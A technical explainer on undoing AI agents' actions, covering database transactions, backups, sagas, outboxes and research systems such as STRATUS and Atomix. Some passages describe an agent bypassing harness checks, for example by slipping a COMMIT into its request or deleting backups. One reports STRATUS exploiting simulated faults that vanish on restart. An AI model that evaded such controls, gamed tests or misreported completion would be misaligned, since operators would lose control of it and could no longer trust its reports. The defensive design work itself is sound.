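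Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, avoid asking a model at all. A person writes down in advance how to reverse each tool's effects, and software uses these entries to score a proposed series of calls from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse receives the author's confidence in that entry, *w*. If the call has only a lossy compensation, such as a cancellation with a fee, the score is *w* × (1 − loss). Calls with irreversible or external effects score 0. The series as a whole gets the score of its weakest step:

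score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step *n*)

For example, a cancellation with *w* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81, just above the cut-off of 0.80 that Kang and colleagues use. If the agent also sends an email, the whole series scores 0 and the software blocks it. Taking the minimum score catches a single dangerous step but misses the 5,000 order changes, because each would score close to 1.

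Kang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the method with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, but a version that refused nearly every change did about as well there, so the gain may have come from refusing more often rather than from the classification. On the retail tasks, the score of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, the software most often blocked returns of delivered orders, which customers may legitimately request. The same rule would stop the refund agent from doing its job. Irreversibility is a reason to hold back or check an action, but the operator still has to decide whether the action is right.

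### Undoing actions through other organisations

Chan and colleagues propose rollback infrastructure outside the harness, with mechanisms that void or reverse an agent's actions and interfaces through which people request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies already take down posts. Chan and colleagues would extend such services to more areas and prepare them for more requests. They also suggest that two users could let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that someone manipulated one of the agents.

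This would help most when an action is hard to undo because someone else controls the system. If the payment provider let the shop recall a mistaken refund within a day, the shop would lose much less money to the refund agent's errors. This approach would help less with leaks of sensitive information. Chan and colleagues include these among the actions that standard procedures could undo, but taking down a leaked file only limits how many more people see it. They accept that nobody can undo physical harm caused by a robot, and suggest prevention or compensation instead.

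Other companies may have little reason to cooperate with rollbacks. Chan and colleagues point out that merchants would find it harder to predict demand if customers' agents could reverse orders freely, so governments might have to require cooperation. Easy reversal could also make developers and users less careful, because whoever ran the rollback service would bear the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollback as a form of insurance, so that users would pay part of the cost through premiums and deductibles.

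Researchers have so far built little of this. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the research it surveys, which focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors. The survey covers research, so it offers little evidence about commercial products.

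## Transactions, rollback and restoring an agent's database changes

An operator can undo an agent's uncommitted changes to the operator's own database with rollback, which database engineers have relied on since the 1970s. After the changes are committed, the operator depends on copies of the data that it made earlier.

### The four properties of a transaction

Engineers describe transactions by four properties: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, often shortened to ACID. Atomicity is the all-or-nothing rule that defines a transaction. To record a refund, the refund agent marks the order as refunded and adds a line to the shop's ledger in one transaction. If the agent crashes between the two steps, the database discards the first change, so the order and the ledger still match.

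Consistency means that a transaction leaves the database in a state that satisfies its rules. The database checks these rules itself, but only the ones someone has written down. If one rule is that the refunds on an order cannot exceed what the customer paid, the database rejects a $400 refund on a $40 order, whatever the model has read or concluded.

Isolation means that transactions running at the same time have the same result as if they had run one after another. Without it, two agents could both read that an order has no refund and then both record one. (Papers from the early 1980s sometimes call this property consistency.)

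Durability means that committed changes survive a crash. That applies to the agent's mistakes as well as its correct work, so the best time to check a change is just before commit.

### How rollback works

*The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) describes how an experimental IBM database undid transactions. For every change, System R logged the row's identifier, its old and new values, and a pointer to the same transaction's previous log record. To roll back a transaction, the database followed these pointers backward and restored each old value. It used the new values to redo committed changes that a crash had wiped from memory.

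A database keeps recently changed data in memory and copies it to disk later. If an order's new status reached the disk before the log record did, and the power then failed, the disk would show the order as refunded, with no record of the earlier status. The database therefore writes the log to disk first, a rule called write-ahead logging. A transaction commits when its commit record reaches the disk.

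After a crash, System R started from the data it had saved to disk at its last checkpoint and read the log from that point. It undid the transactions that had no commit record and redid the ones that had committed since the checkpoint. The system can crash again during recovery, so Gray also requires that undoing or redoing a change twice has the same effect as doing it once.

Suppose the database crashes after the refund agent has updated three orders in an open transaction. When it restarts, it rolls back all three updates, but the agent's conversation still contains three messages reporting success. The harness has to tell the model that the updates are gone, or the model may continue as if they existed.

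A database can also undo part of a transaction by returning to a savepoint, a marker set inside the transaction, and keeping the changes made before it. Gray and colleagues give the example of a ticket agent booking a journey with several flights, who can drop an unavailable flight without re-entering the others. An AI agent updating ten orders could set a savepoint after each one and, if the eighth update failed, return to the state after the seventh. A savepoint does not commit the earlier changes, so a crash before the transaction commits would still remove all seven updates.

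Rollback was already routine in System R. About 97% of its transactions succeeded, and most of the rest failed because of bad input or because the user cancelled. At one transaction per second, this meant about two rollbacks a minute. Logging typically added less than 5% to the number of instructions a transaction executed, though the extra disk writes could add more overhead.

### A row-count check before commit

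Suppose a supplier warns the shop about a faulty batch of kettles, which cost $40 each. Twelve customers bought one, and the refund agent has to mark their orders as due for a refund. The shop has sold 12,000 kettles of this model, and the agent forgets to restrict its command to the faulty batch:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
SET status = 'refund_due'
WHERE product_id = 881;   -- missing: AND batch = 'B12'

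-- The database reports 12,000 changed rows.
-- The harness expected 12.

ROLLBACK;
```

BEGIN opens the transaction. The UPDATE changes 12,000 rows, but other programs still read the old statuses because the transaction has not committed. The harness compares the number of changed rows with the expected number, finds a mismatch and sends ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT. If another program automatically pays every order marked as due, this check prevents it from paying $480,000 instead of the intended $480.

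The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the agent's own condition. If the agent had first counted the matching rows and given the harness that count, the expected number would have been 12,000 and the harness would have committed the change. In this case, the harness could take the number from the supplier's list of serial numbers.

The harness also has to control the commit. If the database tool accepts any SQL text, the model can put COMMIT in the same request as the UPDATE, making the change permanent before the harness can check it. A safer tool accepts one statement at a time and rejects commands that begin or end transactions. The shop can add a second check inside the database with a trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever data changes. The trigger could abort any statement that changes more than 100 orders, even if the agent bypassed the tool. The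 agent's credential must not have permission to disable the trigger.

### Changes that slip through

Many database tools commit each statement as soon as it finishes unless someone has opened a transaction. If the agent omits BEGIN in such a tool, the 12,000 changes are permanent before the harness checks the count, and a later ROLLBACK has no effect.

Some commands commit even inside a transaction. In MySQL and Oracle, commands that change the structure of the database, such as one that adds a column to a table, first commit everything before them in the transaction. If the agent updates the 12,000 orders and then adds a column to record the reason for each refund, the second command makes the first one permanent. PostgreSQL can roll back most structural changes, but it cannot delete a whole database inside a transaction. The refund agent does not need any of these commands, so its credential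 should not permit them.

A wrong change can also pass every check the harness runs. Suppose the agent confuses batch B12 with batch B21, which also went to 12 customers. The count is right and the new rows satisfy the database's rules, so the harness commits. Comparing the changed order numbers with the supplier's list would catch this error, but not an error in the list. Gray and colleagues left the correctness of a transaction to the programmer who wrote it, but an agent often writes a new transaction for each task, so nobody has tested it in advance.

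### Why agents fit badly with long transactions

Transactions work best when they are short. Gray wrote in 1981 that transactions at the largest airlines and banks lasted a second or two. An agent that reads an order, waits for the model to output an action and then writes the result may need a minute, or hours if a person has to approve the change.

A database can enforce isolation by locking each row that a transaction changes and holding the lock until the transaction ends. If it released the lock earlier, a second transaction could use the changed row and commit, and the database could no longer undo the first transaction cleanly. But while the lock is held, any other transaction that needs to change the row has to wait.

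Suppose each refund also updates a row that holds the day's total, and the agent keeps this row locked for 40 seconds while the model writes an email to the customer. All the shop's agents together can then record at most 90 refunds an hour. If the harness opens the transaction only for the final write, which takes 20 milliseconds, the limit rises to 50 refunds a second.

Long transactions also make deadlocks more likely. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a row that the other has locked, and the database has to abort one of them. Gray cites an analysis in which deadlocks per second grow with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions and the fourth power of their size. By this rule, doubling both would produce 64 times as many deadlocks.

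The alternative is to hold no lock while the model works, but then its plan can go stale. The agent may read at 10:00 that an order has no refund, a clerk may refund it 30 seconds later, and the agent may record a second refund at 10:01. A version check prevents this. Each row carries a version number that goes up with every change, and the agent's write succeeds only if the number is the one it originally read:

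```sql
-- At 10:00 the agent read order 5531, version 7.
-- The model worked for a minute with no transaction open.

UPDATE orders
SET status = 'refund_due', version = 8
WHERE id = 5531 AND version = 7;

-- 1 row changed: the order was still current.
-- 0 rows changed: read the order again and make a new plan.
```

When changes conflict, a lock makes one writer wait, whereas a version check makes the agent discard the model's work and start again from the new data. If other people and programs change a row at random moments, *r* times a minute on average, and the model needs *t* minutes, the chance that the plan is still current is e^(−*rt*), so the agent needs e^(*rt*) attempts on average. If the model takes one minute, the agent needs about 1.1 attempts for an order that changes every ten minutes. It needs 7.4 for the day's total if that changes every 30 seconds, which is more than seven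 minutes of model time for one refund.

For the total, the harness can avoid both problems by adding $40 to the row's current value instead of writing a total the model calculated earlier. Gray observes that additions and subtractions are also easier to undo. Suppose the total is $1,000, the agent adds $40 and a clerk adds $10. Restoring the total from before the agent's change would give $1,000 and lose the clerk's $10, whereas subtracting $40 gives the correct $1,010. This method doesn't work for a field such as an order's status, which has no amount to subtract.

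Version checks are the better choice for most of an agent's work, since two parties seldom change the same order within a minute, but they detect changes only to the rows they cover. If the agent approved a refund because the customer had received no others that month, the final transaction has to check that condition again and prevent a simultaneous refund from invalidating it. A lock makes more sense when conflicts are frequent or when replanning after a conflict would take a lot of work, and it needs a time limit in case the agent stalls.

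### Recovering after commit

After a mistaken change is committed, the operator needs an earlier copy of the data to undo it. The simplest way to keep one is soft deletion, as in the delayed purge of a customer record. The shop's software only marks a row as deleted, so one command can bring it back. The operator can then withhold permission to delete rows from the agent's credential. Soft deletion does not help when the agent overwrites a value, and a customer's legal right to erasure may eventually require a real deletion.

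A snapshot is a copy of the whole database at one moment. If the shop has nothing else, it loses every change between the last snapshot and the mistake. For a shop that takes 200 orders an hour, the time between snapshots determines the loss:

| Time between snapshots | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4,800 orders | 2,400 orders |
| 1 hour | 200 orders | 100 orders |
| 5 minutes | 17 orders | 8 orders |

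The averages assume that a mistake is equally likely at any time.

Point-in-time restore removes most of this loss by combining a snapshot with the log. The database loads the snapshot, then redoes the committed changes in the log up to a chosen moment, such as the second before the agent's transaction. The restore takes longer with an older snapshot because there is more log to redo. System R redid work about ten times as fast as it had first performed it. At that rate, redoing the 14 hours of log between a 02:00 snapshot and a mistake at 16:00 would take 84 minutes, while hourly snapshots would cut this to at most six minutes. Current databases will have different ratios, which operators have to measure.

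Neither method preserves legitimate work done after the mistake. If the agent errs at 16:00 and the shop notices at 18:00, restoring the database to 15:59 also erases about 400 new orders, whose customers have already paid. It is usually better to restore the old data into a separate database and copy back only the rows that the agent damaged. This is much easier if each row records which task last changed it. Suppose 11,700 of the 12,000 kettle orders were last changed by the agent's task. The shop can restore those statuses automatically, and a clerk can check the other 300 in about five hours at a minute each.

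A database branch lets the agent make its changes on a separate copy, which a person or program can inspect before anything reaches production. A branch needs little extra storage because it shares all unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. System R used a similar method for its files. When a program changed a page of data, the database wrote the new version elsewhere on the disk and left the old one, called the shadow, intact.

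Gray and colleagues found that shadows worked well for private files but not for large shared ones. Several people's changes ended up in the same new version, so discarding it discarded all of them. A branch avoids this problem while the agent works alone, but the problem returns when the shop merges the branch into production. If production receives 200 new orders during the hour the agent spends on a branch, the shop can't replace production with the branch. It has to apply the agent's changes to the current data, using version checks to find conflicts. Branches are therefore most useful for testing a change to the database's structure or a large correction. They also copy customer data, which the agent may then be able to read and disclose.

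All of these copies are useless if the agent can delete them, as the PocketOS incident showed. Gray and colleagues wrote that an archive needs "failure modes independent of" the main storage. They noted that a second disk protects against a broken disk but not against faulty software or a fire in the machine room. Similarly, an agent's credential that can delete both the database and its backups is a shared cause of failure. A live replica does not protect against deletion either, because it copies the agent's deletion within seconds. The shop should keep its backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot reach, and should prevent the agent from shortening how long they are kept.

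### Undo systems built for agents

Rollback also lets an agent try something, discard the result and try again. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before each repair, the system records the current state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. The agent then runs at most 20 commands. If the score is no higher than before, the system commits the repair. Otherwise, a separate component undoes the commands in reverse order. In one example, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

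With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of 13 faults in a test suite. It fixed three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. The version without undo also took longer, about 20 minutes per fault against 14, because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next attempt. Thirteen faults are a small sample and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the exact gain may differ on other faults or with newer models. In a second suite, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared on a restart, and many real faults would return.

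Chen and colleagues prove that the severity score, measured between transactions, never rises above its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To satisfy the second assumption, STRATUS refuses commands it cannot reverse and makes some others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult for the internal state of applications and for interactions with outside systems. The guarantee doesn't cover repairs in progress. In one of their examples, a successful repair raises the score from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and customers would notice the worse service in between. Damage that triggers no alert, such as wrong values in a table, does not affect the score.

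In STRATUS, a fixed rule triggers the undo, whereas *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to the agent. It saves the agent's files and conversation at every step. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier step, restore both to that point and keep a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts reached 78.0%, so a clean start accounts for much of the gain.

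One task shows AgentRewind's advantage over a full restart. The agent repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. An agent without rewind could not recreate the files exactly, and one that restarted lost its repairs each time. With AgentRewind, the agent restored the files and kept its repairs by returning to the step just before the mistake.

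Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When a rewind restored the conversation but not the files, the agent's history no longer matched its files, and the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% rate for agents that never rewound. Restoring the files but not the conversation gave 65.9%. The tests favoured rewinding in one way: after every failed submission, the agent was told the first requirement it had missed. Agents working in companies often don't get this feedback.

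AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's working directory. It does not reverse network requests, calls to outside services or changes inside programs that run elsewhere, so it would not undo changes to most production databases. It also skips files that hold secrets and, if the working directory is a Git repository, that repository's history.

Sun and colleagues redefine the four properties for agents. Atomicity applies to a unit of work that includes model calls and tool calls. Consistency means the result fits the task and the evidence, even if two runs take different routes. Isolation keeps failed attempts and other agents' unfinished work out of the agent's context, and durability preserves both the result and the evidence for it. This definition of consistency addresses the mix-up of batches B12 and B21, which no database rule would catch. But software has to estimate whether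 a result fits the evidence, so this check can be wrong in a way that a row count cannot.

ACID-Agent checks each step with error messages, a review by a language model and a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the agent's choices. It discards steps that fail. On 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6 against 64.0 for Claude Code running on the same Qwen model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the lead shrank to 3.2 points and the cost per task was five times as high. On one group of tasks, leaving failed steps in the agent's files and memory lowered the score from 90.0 to 78.3. These results support keeping failed attempts away from later steps, but they do not test recovery from a damaging write, because the agents analysed files and did not change a live database.

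### Checkpoints in coding agents

Several commercial coding agents offer a similar rewind, but their coverage varies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt. It keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints and by default deletes a session's copies after about 30 days. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes file rewind in the company's kit for building other agents. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it. Cursor saves local snapshots of its agent's edits. Its cloud agents have no restore button because their changes happen on a remote machine, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

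| Tool | What a rewind restores | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with the agent's editing tools; the conversation, if the user chooses | Files changed by shell commands; most edits by subagents; most edits from outside the session; linked files |
| Anthropic's agent kit | Files changed with three editing tools | The conversation; files changed by shell commands |
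| Replit | Project files, settings and conversation; the development database, if the user selects it | The production database, which needs a separate point-in-time restore |
| Cursor | Local files that the agent changed | Manual edits; the work of cloud agents |

The gap for shell commands matters most, because an agent can delete files or change a database from the command line. Suppose a coding agent renames a column in a shop's database with a shell command and edits the website's code to match. When the website fails, the developer rewinds. This restores the old code, which uses the old column name, but the database still has the new one, so the website remains broken. The developer has to reverse the database change separately. Anthropic and Cursor both advise users to keep their permanent history in Git, which would preserve the code but not the contents of a production database.

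### Running a restore drill

An operator can't know that a backup works until they have restored from it. Gray and colleagues reviewed System R's record after its installations had run for a combined total of about 25 years. Almost all the unrecoverable losses they knew of came from operators' errors, such as failing to make backups, or from bugs in the program that copied and restored disks. The system's reliability had also led some users to stop taking precautions.

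The shop can run a drill on a copy of its production system, with its own set of backups and no connection to the payment provider or to customers' email:

1. Give the agent's credential the same permissions as in production, and use it to try to delete the backups and shorten their retention period. Every attempt should fail.
2. Make a known mistake with the credential, such as the 12,000 wrong statuses. Then let a script add new orders and change some of the damaged ones, as customers and employees would.
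3. Ask an employee who does not know what happened to stop the agent and find the transaction and its time.
4. Restore the data into a separate database, up to the moment before the mistake.
5. Check the number of orders, the time of the latest one and a sample of individual rows, and run the shop's software against the restored copy.
6. Copy the damaged rows back, and confirm that the orders and changes from step 2 are still there.

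The shop should time each step and compare the results with two preset limits: how much data it can tolerate losing and how long it can operate without correct records. Suppose the employee takes 20 minutes to find the transaction, loading the snapshot takes 10, replaying the log takes 84, and the checks and repair take another 10. The total is just over two hours. If the limit is one hour, hourly snapshots would cut the total to at most 46 minutes, but finding the transaction faster would not save enough time.

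Gray and colleagues expected operators to make mistakes in rarely used procedures even with regular drills, so the shop should automate as much of the restore as it can. It should also repeat the drill whenever it changes the database's structure or the agent's permissions, because either change can break a restore procedure that worked before.

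## Holding back or compensating actions in outside services

Even a perfect restore of the shop's database doesn't reverse refunds at the payment provider or recall emails sent to customers, because a database can undo only the changes it stores itself. For actions in another company's service, the operator can use compensation, which means letting the agent act and offsetting the action if the task later fails, or staging, which means holding the action back until a person or a program has checked the task.

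### Sagas and compensation

Garcia-Molina and Salem made compensation a systematic method in *SAGAS* (1987). To stop long database transactions from delaying shorter ones, they proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Other transactions can run between the steps. Either every step completes, or the database runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that did.

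Each step T1 to Tn has a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If T3 fails after T1 and T2 have completed, the system runs C2 and then C1. It works backward because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, an agent that booked a hotel and then an airport transfer to it should cancel the transfer first, while the hotel booking it refers to still exists.

Since each step commits immediately, a saga holds no locks while the model works, which suits slow agents. The refund agent's task has three steps:

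| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Mark the order as refunded in the shop's database | Restore the earlier status |
| T2 | Refund $40 through the payment provider | Cancel the refund if the provider still allows it; otherwise ask the customer to repay |
| T3 | Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the provider rejects the refund because the customer's card has expired, the harness runs C1 to correct the order's record, and the customer has not yet been told anything. If the agent had sent the email first, the customer would have read that $40 was on its way, and the shop would have to send a correction. At 30 refunds an hour and a 3% rejection rate, emailing first would produce about seven false confirmations in an eight-hour day.

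The email goes last because it has the weakest compensation and no other step needs its result. If the email fails after the refund has gone through, the harness can send it later.

Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a guide from a company that makes software for long-running tasks, shows how to build the list of compensations while an agent works. In its example, each booking tool adds a cancellation to a list just before it makes the booking. If a tool fails permanently, the harness takes over from the model and runs the cancellations in reverse order. Because each cancellation is added first, the list can include one for a booking that never happened. Restate therefore advises developers to write compensations that are safe to repeat and that work even if there is nothing to cancel.

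### Who chooses the compensation

Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, some researchers have asked language models to write the compensating actions too. In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a person approves a plan, and models then write the agents that carry it out and a compensating agent for each step. A separate agent checks every result before it counts as committed.

Chang and Geng tried this on four planning problems in March 2025, with models that are now old. One problem was to get friends to a wedding photo session with two cars after a traffic accident. When DeepSeek R1 replanned at 1:00 p.m., it sent a driver to an airport the driver had reached at 12:40. SagaLLM guards against such errors by logging completed actions outside the model. Chang and Geng present example schedules rather than success rates, and the problems involve no real bookings. Their tests therefore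 provide little evidence about compensation in outside services.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to handle recovery. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC compensates for the logged actions in reverse order and reports its actions to the model.

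The RAC team wrote three new problems with failures that the prompt did not mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAC handled eight of the nine runs correctly, SagaLLM four, and an ordinary agent told to recover from failures three. SagaLLM's published code failed when the RAC team ran it, so they tested a version they had repaired. In an extra test without a spending limit, the repaired version replanned ten times, used five million tokens (the units of text that models process) and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

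With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC lost its advantage over the instructed agent, and each succeeded in six of nine runs. Both failed every run of the problem that most needed compensation, in which an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. Three runs per problem are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that a log does not guarantee recovery. In these tests, RAC also relied on a model to identify the compensating tool for each action.

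If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is risky. If the refund agent has sent an email and the email tool lists no compensation, RAC will skip the email and may report a complete rollback. Treating such a tool as irreversible and holding back its calls would be safer.

### Where compensation falls short

Compensation starts only after someone or something detects a failure. If the refund agent pays $400 instead of $40, every call succeeds and the saga completes. *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?*, a blog post from WSO2, the company behind RAC, acknowledges that RAC cannot handle a wrong answer that produces no error.

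Cancelling can also cost money. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses €900. The agent could have avoided this loss by adding up the prices before booking. WSO2 says RAC does not yet account for cancellation fees.

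Even a free and successful cancellation may come too late, because a saga's steps are visible to other people and programs before the saga finishes. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, one branch of an agent's work reserves a meeting room and a second branch sends invitations that name the room. The system then abandons the first branch and successfully cancels the reservation, but the guests still have invitations to that room.

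A compensation is a call to an outside service, so it can fail like any other. The harness should retry it a limited number of times, then record any actions not yet compensated and alert a person. It should report the task as fully undone only if every compensation succeeded.

### Staging actions in an outbox

Staging makes it possible to stop the $400 refund before any money moves. The usual method is an outbox, a database table of actions that the system has not yet carried out. The agent's refund and email tools only add rows to this table. A separate program, the sender, later reads the approved rows and calls the payment provider and the email service.

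```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders
SET status = 'refund_pending', version = 8
WHERE id = 5531 AND version = 7;   -- roll back if this changes 0 rows

INSERT INTO outbox (task, step, action, order_id, amount, state)
VALUES (902, 1, 'refund', 5531, 40.00, 'held'),
       (902, 2, 'email',  5531, 40.00, 'held');

COMMIT;
```

The order and the outbox are in the same database, so one transaction covers both. If the harness crashes, either the order is marked as pending and the refund is in the outbox, or neither change is saved.

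Once the agent has finished, the harness checks the task as a whole. It confirms that the customer paid at least the refund amount, that the order has no earlier refund, and that the email goes to the right customer and states the right amount. If the check passes, the harness releases the rows. The sender then makes the refund, waits for the provider to confirm it, and sends the email. If the check fails, the harness marks the rows as cancelled and restores the order's status, and nobody outside the shop has seen any of the changes.

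The outbox protects only the actions that go through it, so the shop should give the payment credential only to the sender and restrict the agent to adding held rows.

With staging, the agent receives only a notice that the action is queued, not the provider's answer. The notice should make clear that the action hasn't happened yet, or the model may tell a customer that the money has been sent. Staging won't work if the agent needs the provider's answer to continue, as in a negotiation.

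A held action can also go out of date. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to put a validated copy of some data into use. Before it does, an audit might add a note to the record, which is harmless, or a new validation might fail, which makes the plan unsafe. Both events change the record's version number, so a version check would block the action either way. The sender of a held refund should therefore check the condition that matters, such as whether the order still has no refund, immediately before it pays, so that a clerk's note on the order doesn't block a valid refund.

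An outbox also can't make two irreversible actions at different companies take effect together. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier and place a courier order that can't be cancelled. The sender has to do one first, and the second may fail permanently after the first has succeeded. The harness can limit the harm by choosing which action to release first and reporting exactly what went out, but from outside the companies' systems it can't rule out one action succeeding without the other.

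### Try-confirm-cancel

Some services offer a middle course called try-confirm-cancel. The "try" request makes a reservation, which a later request either confirms or cancels. For example, a hotel might hold a room for 15 minutes. The agent reserves everything it needs, and the harness confirms the reservations only after checking the whole plan.

In the trip example, the agent would hold the €900 flight and the €700 hotel, find that the total was too high, and cancel both without losing money. The holds should expire automatically in case the harness crashes before cancelling them. The method also requires each company to honour its hold until it expires, because the trip is incomplete if the airline confirms and the hotel refuses.

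The refund agent could use reservations only if the payment provider let the shop prepare a refund without paying it, a feature the shop can't add itself. Email has no equivalent, so the confirmation email would still go through the outbox.

| | Compensation | Outbox | Try-confirm-cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outside service sees before the check | The finished action | Nothing | A reservation |
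| What the service must offer | A way to offset the action | Nothing extra | Reservations that the caller can confirm or cancel |
| What the agent receives | The real result | A notice that the action is in the queue | The details of the reservation |
| What happens if the check fails | An offsetting action, perhaps with a fee | The harness cancels the row | The harness cancels the reservation |

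### Atomix

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation and staging, and add rules for several agents that work on the same data. A developer writes an adapter for each tool, a short piece of code that names the resources a call touches and assigns its effect to a class. There are three main classes:

- Atomix runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. This class includes purchases that are refundable for a fee.
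- It postpones bufferable actions, such as writing a local file, until the task commits.
- It also holds irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the task commits.

Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle by chat and again by email, and two refund agents take up the same order. Atomix would handle them as follows:

1. It opens a transaction for each agent and numbers them in order, say 41 and 42.
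2. Both agents read order 5531, and Atomix records the version they saw. Each agent then requests a refund and an email, which Atomix holds.
3. When all of an agent's calls have returned, the harness seals its transaction. The list of what the agent has read and wants to change is now final, and Atomix aborts the transaction if another call tries to join it.
4. Transaction 42 waits until no earlier transaction that touches order 5531 can still arrive or remain unfinished. Agents working on other orders do not have to wait.
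5. Transaction 41 commits. Atomix releases its refund and email, and the order's version changes.
6. Atomix finds that transaction 42 relied on the old version and aborts it, discarding the second refund and email. The agent tries again and sees that the customer already has the money.

For the fourth step, Atomix keeps a number for each resource *r*, called its frontier. The harness raises the frontier to 42 only when every transaction on that resource with a number below 42 has committed or aborted. A transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) may commit only if

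frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or will change.

This rule works only if the list of resources is complete, so sealing comes first. The frontier must also be raised at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised it too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order. When they never raised it, all 200 waited indefinitely. A stuck agent can therefore block others until a time limit expires.

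If a task aborts after running reversible actions, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order. If the flight fell through in a holiday booking, it would cancel the hotel and car and discard the confirmation email. The hotel would still have seen the booking, so reversible actions still have the visibility problem of sagas.

Atomix controls when an action takes effect but does not check whether the action is right. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions by itself, but none after the developers added a check that runs just before commit. For the refund agent, the shop would use this check to compare the refund with the order.

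### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues built their own tests and their own versions of the competing methods, so the results compare techniques rather than commercial products. The main test used simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a fixed chance of an artificial fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unresolved effects.

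Atomix succeeded cleanly in 17 of 30 runs (57%) when each call had a 30% chance of a fault. Six alternatives, including compensation alone and try-confirm-cancel, succeeded in 0% to 7% of runs. Checkpoint replay, which returns the agent to a saved state and runs the steps again, reached 53%, statistically tied with Atomix. The two also tied in a test with 114 runs and a 10% fault rate, where Atomix reached 59% and checkpoint replay 54%.

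Atomix's advantage over the other alternatives depends on the benchmark and the pattern of faults. A method that combines locks, a log and rollback scored only 3% on the retail tasks at the 30% fault rate. On two other benchmarks, for website and desktop computer use, it scored 48% and 32%, compared with 57% and 37% for Atomix. When faults came in bursts on the retail tasks, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 60% for agents with no protection. The 30% fault rate is a stress test, since few operators would accept that rate from a payment provider.

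Atomix had a clearer advantage over checkpoint replay in a test of irreversible actions. The team ran tasks that should have been abandoned before an email or similar message went out, with 100 trials for each of five reasons to abandon, such as a failed tool or outdated information. They then counted the messages that reached a real receiving server:

| Method | Messages that escaped, out of 500 |
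|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it was supposed to send, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking every message. Compensation did badly because it acts only after a message has gone out, and replay sometimes sent messages by running a step again.

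Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, but only after the developers wrote special code for the email tool. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that try-confirm-cancel needs about 50 lines of code per tool and locks combined with a log need about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix. The saving is worthwhile for a company with hundreds of tools, but one with three could reasonably use an outbox instead.

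The 300 escaped messages show that the protection depends heavily on the adapter. A developer who labels the email tool reversible switches off the protection without any visible sign. Labels that name too few resources are also dangerous. In a separate test, they led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials, while labels that named too many caused none. An operator should therefore start by labeling tools irreversible and listing resources broadly, and relax those labels only after checking.

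In a test of conflicts between agents, four agents worked on the same order, some to cancel it and others to change its address. Without coordination, about five conflicting changes took effect per run. Locking the order during each call barely helped, because another agent could still act between the first agent's read and its write. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs. Locking the order for the agent's whole task also prevented conflicts, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they were working on different orders.

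A version check that rejects outdated changes prevented the conflicts without any waiting, but the agents had to redo the rejected work. Mohammadi and colleagues give inconsistent rejection counts, with three per run in one place and 3,000 per 100 runs (30 per run) in another.

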